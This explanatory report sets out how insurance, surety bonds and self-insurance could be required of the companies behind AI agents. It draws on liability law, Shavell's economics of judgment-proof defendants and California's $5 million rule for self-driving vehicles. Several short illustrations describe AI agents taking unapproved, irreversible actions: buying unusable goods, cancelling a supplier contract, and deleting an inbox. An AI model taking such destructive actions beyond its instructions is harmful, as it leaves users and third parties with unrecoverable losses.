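# Insurance and financial security requirements for AI agents

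## What are insurance, bonds and self-insurance, and what is being asked of AI agents?

A financial security requirement is a legal duty to prove, before starting an activity, that one can pay for the harm it may cause. Trucking companies in the United States and contractors who build public works in California have such a duty. Depending on the law, a company meets it by buying an insurance policy or a bond, or by convincing a regulator that its own assets are large enough. Some proposals would place a similar duty on the companies and people behind AI agents.

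An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal stated in ordinary language, then plans and carries out the steps with little or no human approval of each one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers, academics and AI company staff, lists placing orders, moving funds and modifying software among agents' actions. These actions are consequential, meaning they have legal, financial or physical effects that can't be undone without cost. Sending a binding offer is also consequential, but drafting a letter is not. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li imagines an insurance claims adjuster's agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. Li also describes a real case in which the open-source agent OpenClaw irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at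 Meta's AI laboratory.

### The parties and an example

No jurisdiction recognizes an AI agent as a legal person, as Li notes, so any duty to pay must fall on someone in the chain behind it. The model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains the underlying AI model. The agent developer builds the agent on top of a model, as Cursor does for programming and Harvey does for legal work. A model provider may also be an agent developer. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work, such as a bank or a hospital group. The user gives the agent its instructions, and is often the deployer or one of its employees. An agent may also harm people outside this chain, who had no part in building, choosing or running it.

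In an invented case, a furniture maker deploys a purchasing agent and asks it to reorder oak boards before a busy month. The agent instead buys $40,000 of walnut veneer, cut to size, which the seller will not take back and the furniture maker cannot use or resell. It also cancels a contract with a supplier that has already made a batch of hinges to the furniture maker's design, and the supplier loses $60,000. Nobody at the furniture maker sees the order or the cancellation before the agent sends it.

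The $40,000 is the furniture maker's own loss, which insurers call a first-party loss. The $60,000 is the supplier's loss, which the furniture maker has to pay only if the law holds it responsible for what its agent did. We assume here that the law does, and that no one else in the chain shares the blame unless we say otherwise.

Which of the two kinds of loss applies depends on who runs the agent. If the furniture maker had hired an outside purchasing service that deployed the agent, both sums could become claims by other people against the service.

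### Who pays, and who bears the cost

Liability insurance pays compensation that the policyholder legally owes to others. If the supplier claims $60,000 from the furniture maker, the furniture maker passes the claim to its insurer, which pays the supplier. The policy typically also pays for lawyers to contest the claim.

The insurer normally cannot then recover the money from the furniture maker. An insurer that has paid a loss may sue the person who caused it, a right called subrogation, but US courts do not let it sue its own customer over the loss it insured. The New York Appellate Division gave two reasons for this rule in *Phoenix Ins. Co. v Stamell* (2005). Without it, an insurer could pass the loss back to the customer who had paid for protection against it. An insurer that hoped to recover from its customer would also have less reason to defend that customer vigorously. The furniture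 maker's insurer could still sue someone else at fault, such as the agent developer if faulty software caused the cancellation.

First-party cover pays the policyholder's own losses. Here the insurer would pay the furniture maker $40,000 for the useless veneer, and the supplier would get nothing from the policy. The New York case involved this type of cover. In October 2001 a student lit a candle in her college room, fell asleep and started a fire that spread through the residence hall. The college's insurer paid the college $211,231 and sued the student. She argued that the college's policy also insured her, which would have protected her from the suit. The court disagreed and allowed the insurer to recover from her, though it acknowledged that most other states protect tenants against their landlord's insurer in comparable cases. Whether a first-party insurer can recover what it paid can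 therefore depend on who else the policy protects. An agent developer worried about suits by its customers' insurers would have reason to ask to be insured under those customers' policies.

A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay claims up to a fixed sum if the company it vouches for does not. *Surety Bonds*, from the North Carolina Department of Insurance, lists three parties: the principal, who owes the obligation; the obligee, whom the bond protects; and the surety, the insurance company that issues the bond. Suppose the furniture maker is the principal on a $100,000 bond that protects anyone its agent harms. If the furniture maker fails to pay the supplier, the surety pays the $60,000 and then demands the money back from the furniture maker. Section 2847 of the California Civil Code gives the surety this right and extends it to necessary costs and expenses.

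This right to recover is the main difference between a bond and a liability policy, and in California it lets a bond cover deliberate wrongdoing that a liability policy cannot. In the California Court of Appeal's *Washington Internat. Ins. Co. v. Superior (G. K. Backlund, Inc.) Court* (1998), a road contractor had allegedly withheld money from a subcontractor, and state law added a penalty of 2% a month. The contractor's surety objected to paying the penalty, citing a California statute under which insurers are not liable for a customer's wilful acts. The court held that the statute did not apply to bonds, because the contractor would have to repay whatever the surety paid and so would still bear the consequences of its conduct.

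A surety can recover what it pays out only if the principal still has money. The Supreme Court of California, in *Cates Construction, Inc. v. Talbot Partners* (1999), described suretyship as an arrangement in which "the risk of loss remains with the principal" and the surety only lends its credit, but the facts of that case show how the loss can fall on the surety. A surety had issued a $3.9 million performance bond for a condominium project in Malibu. The developer paid a premium of $27,000 for it and a companion bond, and the contractor signed an agreement to repay the surety. The contractor then abandoned the job and went out of business. The court held the surety liable for the developer's losses from delay, which the trial judge had put at $2,596,600. A surety is unlikely to recover much of that sum from a company that has stopped trading.

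Sureties therefore assess customers much as a bank assesses borrowers. According to the California Court of Appeal, an insurer sets premiums by predicting claims across a pool of customers, while a surety looks at one principal's financial stability, the size of the obligation and the likelihood of default. Shahinian and Kantar's *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity* quotes a federal appeals court as saying that insurers expect losses and build them into premiums, whereas sureties issue bonds expecting none. A new AI agent company with good software but little capital might therefore be able to get insurance before it could get a bond.

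Shahinian and Kantar explain that courts generally resolve unclear wording in an insurance policy against the insurer, but in most states hold a surety only to the strict terms of its bond. In California, bonds required by statute are a partial exception, because the statute's provisions become part of the bond even if the bond does not mention them.

With self-insurance, no outside party pays. The furniture maker pays the supplier $60,000 from its own funds and absorbs the $40,000 as well. In the legal sense used here, a company without a policy is self-insured only if a regulator has permitted it to rely on its own proven assets.

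| Instrument | Loss covered in the example | Who pays first | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | Supplier's $60,000 | Insurer | Insurer, unless it recovers from someone else at fault |
| First-party cover | Furniture maker's $40,000 | Insurer | Insurer, unless it recovers from someone else at fault |
| Surety bond | Supplier's $60,000 | Surety, if the furniture maker does not pay | Furniture maker, or the surety if the furniture maker cannot repay |
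| Self-insurance | Both | Furniture maker | Furniture maker |

### The terms of a policy

The table assumes that the insurer pays the whole loss. In practice, the amount the insurer pays depends on the terms of the policy, and the figures below show each term separately.

The premium is the price of the policy, say $3,000 a year. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides a premium into the loss the insurer expects and a loading for capital, administration and profit. If the insurer expects a firm like the furniture maker to have one $60,000 claim every thirty years, the expected loss is $2,000 a year and the loading is the remaining $1,000.

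A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. With a $5,000 deductible, the furniture maker pays the first $5,000 of the supplier's claim and the insurer pays $55,000. Some policies instead have a self-insured retention, which works similarly except that the policyholder typically also handles the claim and pays the legal costs within that amount. Despite its name, a retention does not require a regulator's permission.

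An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. Suppose the furniture maker's first-party policy excludes any order above $25,000 that no employee approved. The insurer then owes nothing for the $40,000 of veneer. Many older policies neither exclude AI losses nor mention them, so an insurer may have to pay for such losses without having included them in the premium. Insurers call this silent cover. Affirmative cover names AI losses and specifies what the insurer will pay.

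The per-incident limit is the most the insurer pays for one event. If it is $50,000, the supplier receives $50,000 from the insurer and must recover the other $10,000 from the furniture maker. The aggregate limit is the most the insurer pays for all events in the policy period, usually a year. Suppose the aggregate limit is $100,000 and the agent wrongly cancels three suppliers' contracts in separate incidents, costing each supplier $60,000. The insurer pays $50,000 to each of the first two suppliers and nothing to the third. The furniture maker owes the remaining $80,000.

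Insurers write these terms partly to deal with two problems. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else bears the loss. Once insured, the furniture maker might stop checking the agent's orders, and a deductible gives the furniture maker a reason to keep checking. Adverse selection happens when the insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones and charges them all the same price. The riskiest customers then buy the most cover, while careful ones find it too expensive.

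Another difficulty is accumulation risk, the risk that many of an insurer's policies produce claims at once. One fault in a widely used model could lead thousands of AI purchasing agents to cancel contracts in the same week, so claims that the insurer had treated as independent would arrive together.

### What a requirement adds

Under ordinary liability law, the furniture maker may switch on its agent with no insurance and almost nothing in the bank. The supplier can sue after a loss, but a court award is worth little if the defendant doesn't have the assets to pay it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. A financial security requirement can leave the rules on who is liable unchanged, but it makes the company prove, before the activity begins, that it would be able to pay.

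In US trucking, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum Levels of Financial Responsibility for Motor Carriers* bars companies within its scope from operating a vehicle until they have the required security in effect. For ordinary freight in larger trucks, the amount is $750,000. A company may prove it has this security with an insurance policy carrying a prescribed amendment, a surety bond, or written authorisation to self-insure from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the industry's safety regulator. A self-insured company must also keep a satisfactory safety rating. Members of the public may ask to see the proof, and an insurer or trucking company cancelling a policy must ordinarily give the other 35 days' notice.

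A requirement can also change the insurance itself. The FMCSA's *Endorsement for Motor Carrier Policies of Insurance for Public Liability* (2017), a prescribed policy amendment, requires the insurer to pay a final court judgment for negligence up to the stated limit, even if the trucking company has broken the terms of its policy. The company must then reimburse the insurer for anything the policy alone would not have obliged it to pay. For those losses the insurer is much like a surety, which is an exception to the usual rule that an insurer cannot recover from its own customer. The limit applies separately to each accident, so payments for one do not reduce the amount available for the next.

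A requirement of this kind for AI agents would make the furniture maker, or the developer of its agent, show an insurance policy, a bond or an approval to self-insure before the agent placed its first order. US states already require this kind of security, in fixed amounts, for self-driving vehicles.

Private contracts can achieve part of the same result without a statute. Hua and colleagues propose a payment standard under which a third party holds the agent service's fee in escrow until the work passes an agreed check. If the agent must handle the customer's money, the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter, and the service may have to pledge collateral before it receives the funds. This compensates the customer who hired the service. It could help with the $40,000 of veneer if an outside service had run the agent, but the hinge supplier is not a party to the arrangement.

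A statute can protect outsiders like the supplier if it covers their kind of loss. The trucking rule covers bodily injury, damage to tangible property and environmental restoration. The supplier's $60,000 loss from a cancelled contract is purely financial, so a law for purchasing agents that copied the trucking definitions would not cover it.

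## Why require proof of ability to pay when victims can sue?

The supplier in the earlier example can already sue the furniture maker for its $60,000. Lawsuits compensate victims, and the prospect of being sued gives companies a reason to prevent losses. Neither compensation nor deterrence works well if the defendant has too little money to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzed how such a defendant behaves, and economists who study compulsory insurance still start from that analysis.

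### How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

Suppose a company has assets A and could cause harm L. It spends x on care, and the chance of harm, p(x), falls as x rises. If the harm happens, the company loses either L or everything it owns, whichever is smaller. A company that wants the lowest average cost therefore chooses x to minimize

x + p(x) · min(A, L)

Other people bear whatever the company cannot pay, so the cost to society as a whole is

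x + p(x) · L

If A is at least as large as L, the two expressions are the same. If A is smaller, the company ignores part of the harm and spends too little on preventing it.

Suppose an agent developer has $1 million in assets, and its agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to outsiders. For $50,000 a year, the developer could add a safeguard that holds unusual payments until a person approves them, which would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $200,000 to $100,000 a year, so society would gain $100,000 for $50,000. But the developer can lose no more than $1 million, so it skips the safeguard, which would cut its own expected loss by only $10,000 a year, from $20,000 to $10,000.

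Under strict liability, where the developer owes compensation however careful it was, it would need assets of $5 million before the safeguard paid for itself. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the care the law requires owes nothing. If courts required this safeguard, buying it would remove all of the developer's expected liability instead of half, so assets of $2.5 million would be enough. Shavell shows that a negligence rule generally reduces the problem in this way but does not eliminate it.

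Limited assets can also lead a developer to launch an agent that society would be better off without. Suppose the agent would earn the developer $100,000 a year before any payments for harm, but care and expected harm would together cost $150,000 a year even with the safeguard. The developer expects to pay out only $20,000 a year, so it launches the agent anyway.

The developer has little reason to buy insurance, because nine-tenths of the premium on a $10 million policy would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk buys no insurance if its assets are smaller than the possible harm, and a risk-averse company buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level. Advocates of compulsory insurance rely heavily on this result.

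Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that the formula counts only the assets a company has now and ignores the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. A startup with $1 million in the bank and good prospects may therefore be more careful than the example implies. But Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks startup founders tend to be overconfident, and cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect.

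### What compulsory insurance changes

Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $10 million of liability insurance. The insurer charges exactly the loss it expects and can check whether the safeguard is in place. The premium is $200,000 without the safeguard and $100,000 with it, so the developer buys the safeguard for $50,000. It also drops any agent that would earn only $100,000 a year, because the safeguard and the premium together cost $150,000.

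A smaller requirement may not change the developer's choice. With $3 million of cover, the safeguard lowers the premium by $30,000. A $10 million loss would still use up the policy and the developer's own $1 million, so the safeguard also saves the developer about $10,000 in expected losses. The $40,000 total is less than the safeguard costs. In this example, the developer buys the safeguard only if the required cover exceeds $4 million.

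If the insurer cannot see the safeguard, the premium does not fall. A fully insured developer also has none of its own assets at stake, so it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. An uninsured developer would have bought an equally effective safeguard priced at $8,000, because that would have saved it $10,000, but a fully insured developer would not have bought it.

Partial cover can also weaken incentives because the premium leaves the developer with less to lose. If the developer has $3 million of cover and the insurer can't see whether it uses the safeguard, an accident would still bankrupt it. But after paying the $60,000 premium it has only $940,000 to lose, so the safeguard is worth $9,400 to it instead of $10,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, calls this premium-related moral hazard. The effect is small here,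 but it would matter more if the premium took a large share of a company's assets.

| Required cover | Can the insurer see the safeguard? | Saving on premium | Saving on the developer's own expected loss | Does it buy the $50,000 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No insurer | $0 | $10,000 | No |
| $3 million | Yes | $30,000 | About $10,000 | No |
| $10 million | Yes | $100,000 | $0 | Yes |
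| $3 million | No | $0 | $9,400 | No |
| $10 million | No | $0 | $0 | No |

Whether compulsory insurance makes companies more careful depends on what insurers can observe. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of an electric utility with a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily confirm that the utility has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well it trains its operators. With AI agents, an insurer could probably confirm that large payments need an employee's approval, but it would be much harder to tell whether the employee reads the payment requests before approving them.

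A regulator that could check whether companies had installed a safeguard could order them to install it. Shavell (2005) assumes in his model that the state cannot see how much care a company takes, and suggests that insurers may have more expertise in monitoring. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes a similar assumption about the most advanced AI models. Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, and insurers would judge which models were safe. If insurers know no more than regulators, this part of the argument fails.

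Another advantage of compulsory insurance is that it deters developers from launching agents that earn less than the premium, even when the insurer cannot monitor them. An insurer that cannot check for the safeguard will assume it is missing and charge $200,000, so a developer whose agent earns $100,000 will not launch it. A safety rule alone would not have this effect, because a company that complied would still not pay for the remaining harm.

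### Minimum assets as an alternative

A law could instead bar companies whose assets fall below a set minimum. If the minimum were $5 million, every developer that met it would have enough at stake to buy the safeguard, and no insurer would need to monitor developers.

But the asset rule also shuts out companies whose activity is worthwhile. Suppose the $1 million developer's agent would earn $400,000 a year, well above the $150,000 cost of the safeguard and the remaining expected harm. The developer could operate under compulsory insurance by paying its $100,000 premium, but the asset rule would require it to raise another $4 million first. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars, but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who would willingly pay that $100,000.

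Shavell's 2005 paper formally compares a minimum asset requirement with an insurance requirement under which people can count their own assets and insure the rest. The best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset minimum if insurers can observe how much care people take, but either may do better if insurers cannot.

In one of Shavell's examples, an asset minimum works better than an insurance requirement. An activity may cause a harm of 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance from 15% to 10%. A person with assets of 50 takes the precaution because it saves 2.50 in expected losses. A person with assets of 20 would save only 1, so does not take it. Without the precaution the expected harm is 15, and nobody gains more than 13 from the activity, so the poorer people should stay out. An asset minimum of 50 excludes them. An insurance requirement would have to exceed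 86.66 to make the activity too expensive for them, and at that level the richer people would have to buy insurance too. After paying for it, they would have so little left to lose that they would stop taking the precaution.

These results apply to precautions that make harm less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked the model for precautions that make harm smaller and found that completely banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be the best policy. The developer's situation suggests why. If a daily spending cap on its agent would reduce the possible harm from $10 million to $5 million, the developer would still lose its entire $1 million either way, so it gains nothing from the cap. Spending caps are an obvious safeguard for agents that make payments, so this version of the problem is especially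 relevant to them.

A law could accept several kinds of proof that a company can pay. In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, Faure and Li (2022) argue that if the law accepted only insurance, insurers would in effect decide which AI systems could operate. Nobody could lawfully use a system that no insurer would cover. Faure and Li would also accept bonds, bank guarantees, self-insurance and arrangements in which companies share one another's losses. These options would probably help wealthy companies more than small ones, since a surety would hesitate to issue a $10 million bond for a company with $1 million.

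### Compensation and deterrence

Shavell suspects that most existing requirements were adopted more to compensate victims than because of any theory of incentives. But compensating victims through the courts is expensive. In a 2002 survey of the US tort system that Shavell cites, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, and lawyers and others took the rest. If compensation were the only aim, insurance that people buy for themselves might achieve it more cheaply.

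Some requirements improve compensation for victims without making developers more careful, while others do the reverse. With $3 million of cover, the victims of a $10 million accident receive about $4 million instead of $1 million, but the developer still does not buy the safeguard. With $10 million of cover and an insurer that cannot observe how careful the developer is, victims receive full compensation, but accidents may become more common. Shavell's 1986 paper suggests that in such a case it might be better to require potential victims to carry more insurance. An asset minimum gives the companies that qualify a reason to be careful, but they may have spent their assets or moved them out of reach by the time a victim wins in court.

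Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could reduce the risk from AI through deterrence and still leave the people it protects worse off, if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth to them.

The case for a requirement is weaker when the victims are the company's own customers. Shavell argues that customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the seller a reason to improve it. When customers lack information, a law could require the seller to provide it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) discusses this option for AI legal services, where providers would disclose whether they carry insurance so that clients could avoid those that might be unable to pay.

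Outsiders cannot protect themselves in this way, because they do not choose the product. The hinge supplier is an intermediate case, because it has no contract with the purchasing agent's developer but could have asked the furniture maker for a deposit before making custom hinges. Someone whose records are on another company's system has no comparable chance to bargain before an agent deletes them.

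### Insurance does little without liability

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. A 2025 draft report by a California working group on advanced AI models suggested that encouraging insurance might lead markets to give public safety more weight. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied in *Liability and Insurance Comments* that insurance alone would probably not work. A company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to buy cover, and if a law forces it to, the premium will not reflect the harm it causes. They say companies could avoid liability through gaps in existing law, new legal protections, federal laws that override state liability, or weak enforcement.

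If only one in ten harmful incidents leads to a successful claim, the developer's fair premium for $10 million of cover drops from $200,000 to $20,000 without the safeguard, and from $100,000 to $10,000 with it. The safeguard then saves the developer only $10,000 a year, the same as when it was uninsured, so the developer again skips it. If victims have no legal claim at all, a $10 million policy never pays out, so it costs almost nothing.

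Under first-party cover, the furniture maker's own insurer can pay for the useless veneer without deciding whether anyone was legally at fault. But that does not help outsiders, whom a financial security requirement would mainly protect.

### Which companies and people are judgment-proof?

Faure and Li argue that lawmakers should require financial security only where an activity could cause serious damage that the responsible party could not pay for. They criticize a European Parliament resolution that instead proposed requiring operators of "high-risk" AI to buy insurance. The proposed EU AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk, yet a hiring mistake is unlikely to bankrupt an employer, whereas a restaurant robot that badly burned several guests could bankrupt its owner.

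By this test, small agent developers are strong candidates for a requirement to prove they can pay. They may have few assets and sell the same product to many customers, so the possible harm grows with sales even if the company's wealth does not. If a faulty update led a purchasing agent to cancel a $60,000 contract at each of 500 furniture makers, suppliers would lose $30 million. A developer with $1 million could pay about 3% of that. The furniture makers might be able to cover their own suppliers' losses, but they would have to do so only if the law held them responsible.

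Individuals who run their own agents may also have little to lose, but requiring them to have cover is more likely to shut out worthwhile uses. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. That person's expected liability is $1,000, while $500,000 of required cover would cost $5,000. A business can often borrow against future profits to pay such a premium. Someone whose agent books family holidays gains convenience, which a bank will not lend against. Insurers are also unlikely to check how closely each individual customer supervises an agent. The developer could set limits for all of them, and Shavell notes that extending liability to someone who can observe and control the risk may also improve care.

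Whether the largest companies could pay damages depends on the size of the harm. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it, while smaller AI startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have been able to raise the money from investors. Trout used figures from mid-2025, when OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for the year, and stressed that the startups' finances were volatile.

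Trout concludes that there are stronger reasons than a lack of assets to require large AI developers to insure, namely competition for market share and the fact that rivals benefit from any one company's safety research. Weil disagrees, arguing that the worst harms would far exceed what a developer would fetch in liquidation, and that court awards above that amount add no deterrence. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the same point with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any AI company or insurer could pay.

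The mistakes that AI agents make with orders, payments and contracts will usually cost far less than $20 billion. The largest companies can pay for those from their own funds, so requiring them to prove it would add little. But if a company runs its agents through a subsidiary with few assets, victims could have claims against the subsidiary alone. They might then go unpaid unless the law made the parent company liable too or required the subsidiary to show that it could pay.

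## How do the fixed amounts for self-driving vehicles work?

Nevada passed the first US law on self-driving cars in 2011. California followed in September 2012 with *SB 1298*, which added section 38750 to the state's Vehicle Code and required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write detailed regulations. These took effect in 2014. Before a manufacturer tests a self-driving car on a public road, it must obtain insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance for $5 million and give the DMV evidence of it.

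The law defines the manufacturer as whoever equips the car with the self-driving technology, which may be a carmaker or a technology company that installs its system in another company's cars. The duty therefore falls on the developer of the system, regardless of who is in the driver's seat.

The $5 million must be available for court judgments over personal injury, death or property damage. Like the federal trucking rule, the requirement does not cover purely financial losses. If a stalled test car blocked a street and a restaurant lost an evening's business, the $5 million would not have to cover that loss.

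### Three forms of proof

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets the conditions for each form. A manufacturer that chooses insurance must show a policy that covers its autonomous vehicles. The insurer must hold a California license for that kind of insurance or be an eligible surplus lines insurer, meaning an unlicensed company that the state allows to cover risks licensed insurers avoid. The insurer must also certify that the policy meets section 38750.

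Jose Heftye of the insurance broker Marsh told Business Insurance that arranging enough cover for road tests was "very, very difficult" at first but had become "fairly straightforward". The policies were still based on ordinary motor liability insurance, with other components added. Seventeen manufacturers filed reports on their California tests for 2017, so the requirement evidently did not prevent road testing.

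A manufacturer that chooses a bond must get one with a "penal sum" of $5 million, which is the most the surety can be required to pay. The surety owes money only after a court issues a final judgment against the manufacturer and the manufacturer fails to pay it. The DMV does not accept a deposit in place of the bond.

To self-insure, a manufacturer applies to the DMV for a certificate. The manufacturer must submit audited financial statements showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years, with an opinion from an independent accountant. The DMV may accept a shorter record from a newer company. It must refuse any company whose net worth is below $5 million or that has an unpaid final judgment from a vehicle collision.

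A company's net worth is what it owns minus what it owes, and may consist largely of vehicles and test equipment that would sell for much less in a bankruptcy. The DMV does not require a self-insured company to set any money aside. Self-insurance works much like the minimum asset rule in Shavell's model, except that a company too poor to qualify can buy insurance or a bond instead.

### Does the $5 million renew after each crash?

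A bond's fixed amount is the total available for all claims. California DMV's standard form, the *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Surety Bond* (2021), caps the surety's liability "on all claims whatsoever" at the penal sum, which is the bond's fixed amount. Suppose a manufacturer with a $5 million bond goes bankrupt after two crashes, each of which led to a $4 million judgment. The surety pays $5 million in total, and the victims are $3 million short.

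The insurance conditions specify neither a per-incident limit nor an aggregate limit. The regulation requires the ability to meet "a judgment or judgments" in the amount of $5 million, which suggests that $5 million in total is enough. A policy that paid up to $5 million for each crash would cover both judgments in the example, while a policy with a $5 million aggregate limit would leave the same gap as the bond. Either policy appears to qualify under the regulation's wording.

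Self-insurance doesn't cap what victims can claim, but it also sets no money aside for them. They can seek payment from all of the company's assets, but if it is bankrupt, they must compete with its other creditors. If paying the first judgment takes the company's net worth below $5 million, the DMV can demand new evidence and eventually cancel the certificate, which may stop further testing but doesn't restore the money paid out.

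| Form of proof | What the $5 million refers to | Paid toward two $4 million judgments if the manufacturer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance with a per-incident limit only | Each crash | $8 million |
| Insurance with an aggregate limit | All crashes in the policy period | $5 million |
| Surety bond | All claims on the bond | $5 million |
| Self-insurance | The company's net worth | Whatever victims recover as creditors |

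The amount also stays the same however many cars a manufacturer tests. Under the current rules, the $3,600 application fee for testing with a driver covers ten vehicles, and each further group of up to ten costs $50. Listing 1,000 cars would therefore cost $8,550 in fees, but the required security would still be $5 million. New York instead requires $5 million for each vehicle on a testing application.

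A manufacturer must prove a second $5 million in financial security when it moves from testing to deployment, which includes selling its cars or charging for rides. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* adds this to the security for testing, so a company that does both must prove $10 million altogether. The 2012 statute listed only a bond or self-insurance for deployment, but the DMV's regulations also accept an insurance policy. Each car's owner must still carry the insurance that California requires of every car owner.

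### Filing, cancellation and loss of the permit

The manufacturer files its proof with the DMV and applies for a testing permit, which lasts two years. It must identify every test vehicle by make, model, identification number and license plate. It keeps a copy of the insurance certificate or bond in each car, so a police officer or another driver can find out at the roadside who is financially responsible for the vehicle.

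The California DMV bars a manufacturer from operating test vehicles on public roads while its financial security is not in effect, even if the DMV has not yet suspended the permit. The DMV may not learn of a lapse immediately. The evidence of insurance must show when the policy expires, but the listed conditions don't require the insurer to notify the DMV if it cancels the policy early.

A surety may cancel its bond, but the bond still covers anything that happened before the cancellation. This protects victims, because a lawsuit over a serious injury can take years, and the surety may have stopped doing business with the manufacturer by the time they win.

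The DMV can cancel a self-insurance certificate if the company withholds financial statements, fails to provide further evidence on request or submits fraudulent documents. The company is entitled to a hearing. Section 16053 of the California Vehicle Code, on which the DMV's self-insurance rule draws, requires at least five days' notice before the hearing. Under that section, failure to pay a judgment within 30 days of its becoming final is a reasonable ground for cancellation, though cancellation at that point is too late to help the person who is owed the money.

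### What the 2026 regulations kept and changed

The California DMV adopted a major revision of its rules on April 28, 2026. The first draft (California DMV, 2025) did not change the $5 million clause, and the final version keeps both the amount and the three types of proof. The department still lists the bond and self-insurance forms among its current documents.

The range of permitted vehicles changed much more. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced the end of the state's ban on self-driving vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. A manufacturer of self-driving freight trucks now needs the same $5 million under section 38750 as a manufacturer of small passenger cars, although a loaded truck can do far more damage.

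The DMV also requires much more evidence of safety. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, manufacturers must submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence on at least 14 topics. Before a driverless commercial service can start, a light vehicle must complete at least 100,000 test miles and a heavy one at least 1,000,000, including 200,000 in California. Manufacturers must report collisions, miles traveled, certain system failures and vehicles that get stuck in traffic. The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds that testing or deployment poses an unreasonable risk.

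The industry won some concessions. For example, the California DMV proposed cutting the term of a testing permit from two years to one, but it restored the two-year term after stakeholders commented, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

These changes weaken one economic argument for compulsory insurance, which is that insurers can monitor safety when the state cannot. California's regulator now examines safety itself, can use outside experts, and can withdraw permission to drive. The $5 million requirement probably matters more for compensating victims than for making manufacturers careful.

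### What other states require

*State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026) surveyed all 50 states for the Connecticut legislature in July 2026. Thirty-eight have specific rules on liability cover for operating or testing self-driving vehicles, and 19 of those require only the same cover as for ordinary cars. No state sets a minimum above $10 million.

States usually write the minimum insurance for ordinary cars as three numbers, in thousands of dollars. Arizona's 25/50/15 means $25,000 for one person's injuries, $50,000 for everyone injured in the accident and $15,000 for property damage. Other states set a single amount that covers any mix of injury and property claims.

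| State | What the rule covers | Required cover |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Full operation | 25/50/15, as for ordinary cars |
| Arkansas | Operation after state approval | $750,000 |
| Alabama | Full operation | $100,000 for private vehicles; $1 million per accident for vehicles run by a business; $2 million for automated commercial motor vehicles |
| California | Testing and deployment | $5 million for each |
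| Maine | Testing after state approval | $5 million per occurrence |
| Massachusetts | Testing after state approval | Ordinary car minimums, plus $1 million of motor liability, general liability of $1 million per occurrence and $2 million a year, and a $10 million umbrella policy |

Someone with $1 million in injuries from a self-driving car in Arizona could count on only $25,000 from the required coverage. The rest would have to come from extra insurance or the operator's own assets. A large technology company could pay it, but a small operator might not be able to. Texas takes a similar approach. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, driverless operators certify that they have the coverage the law already requires for their type of vehicle, and their authorization is free and does not expire.

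Arkansas's $750,000 requirement matches the federal minimum for trucks carrying ordinary freight. Alabama is unusual in setting different amounts for different uses. A company running a commercial fleet there needs at least ten times as much cover as a private owner.

Maine's $5 million limit applies per occurrence, so two $4 million crashes would both be within it. California's insurance rule doesn't specify whether its limit is per occurrence or in total. Massachusetts sets both kinds of limit for its general liability policy and adds an umbrella policy, which typically starts paying when the policies beneath it run out. If the umbrella policy covers losses above the $1 million motor policy, as is usual, $11 million would be available for a single crash.

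Some states lower the requirement once testing ends. New Hampshire requires $5 million to test a self-driving vehicle, but to deploy one it requires only $25,000 for injury to one person, $50,000 for all injuries in an accident, and $25,000 for property damage. Companies usually deploy many more cars than they test, though the drop would make sense if the vehicles were much safer by then. Nevada requires $5 million for testing and $1.5 million from companies that run self-driving ride networks.

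### Where does the $5 million come from?

California's bill included the figure by April 2012, but at that time only for testing. Cornwell's *Bill Analysis* (2012), written for the state Senate's transportation committee, gives no reason for the figure. Cornwell noted that the committee had no jurisdiction over the appropriate amount, how the state would enforce it or who should benefit from the insurance, and suggested that another committee consider these issues.

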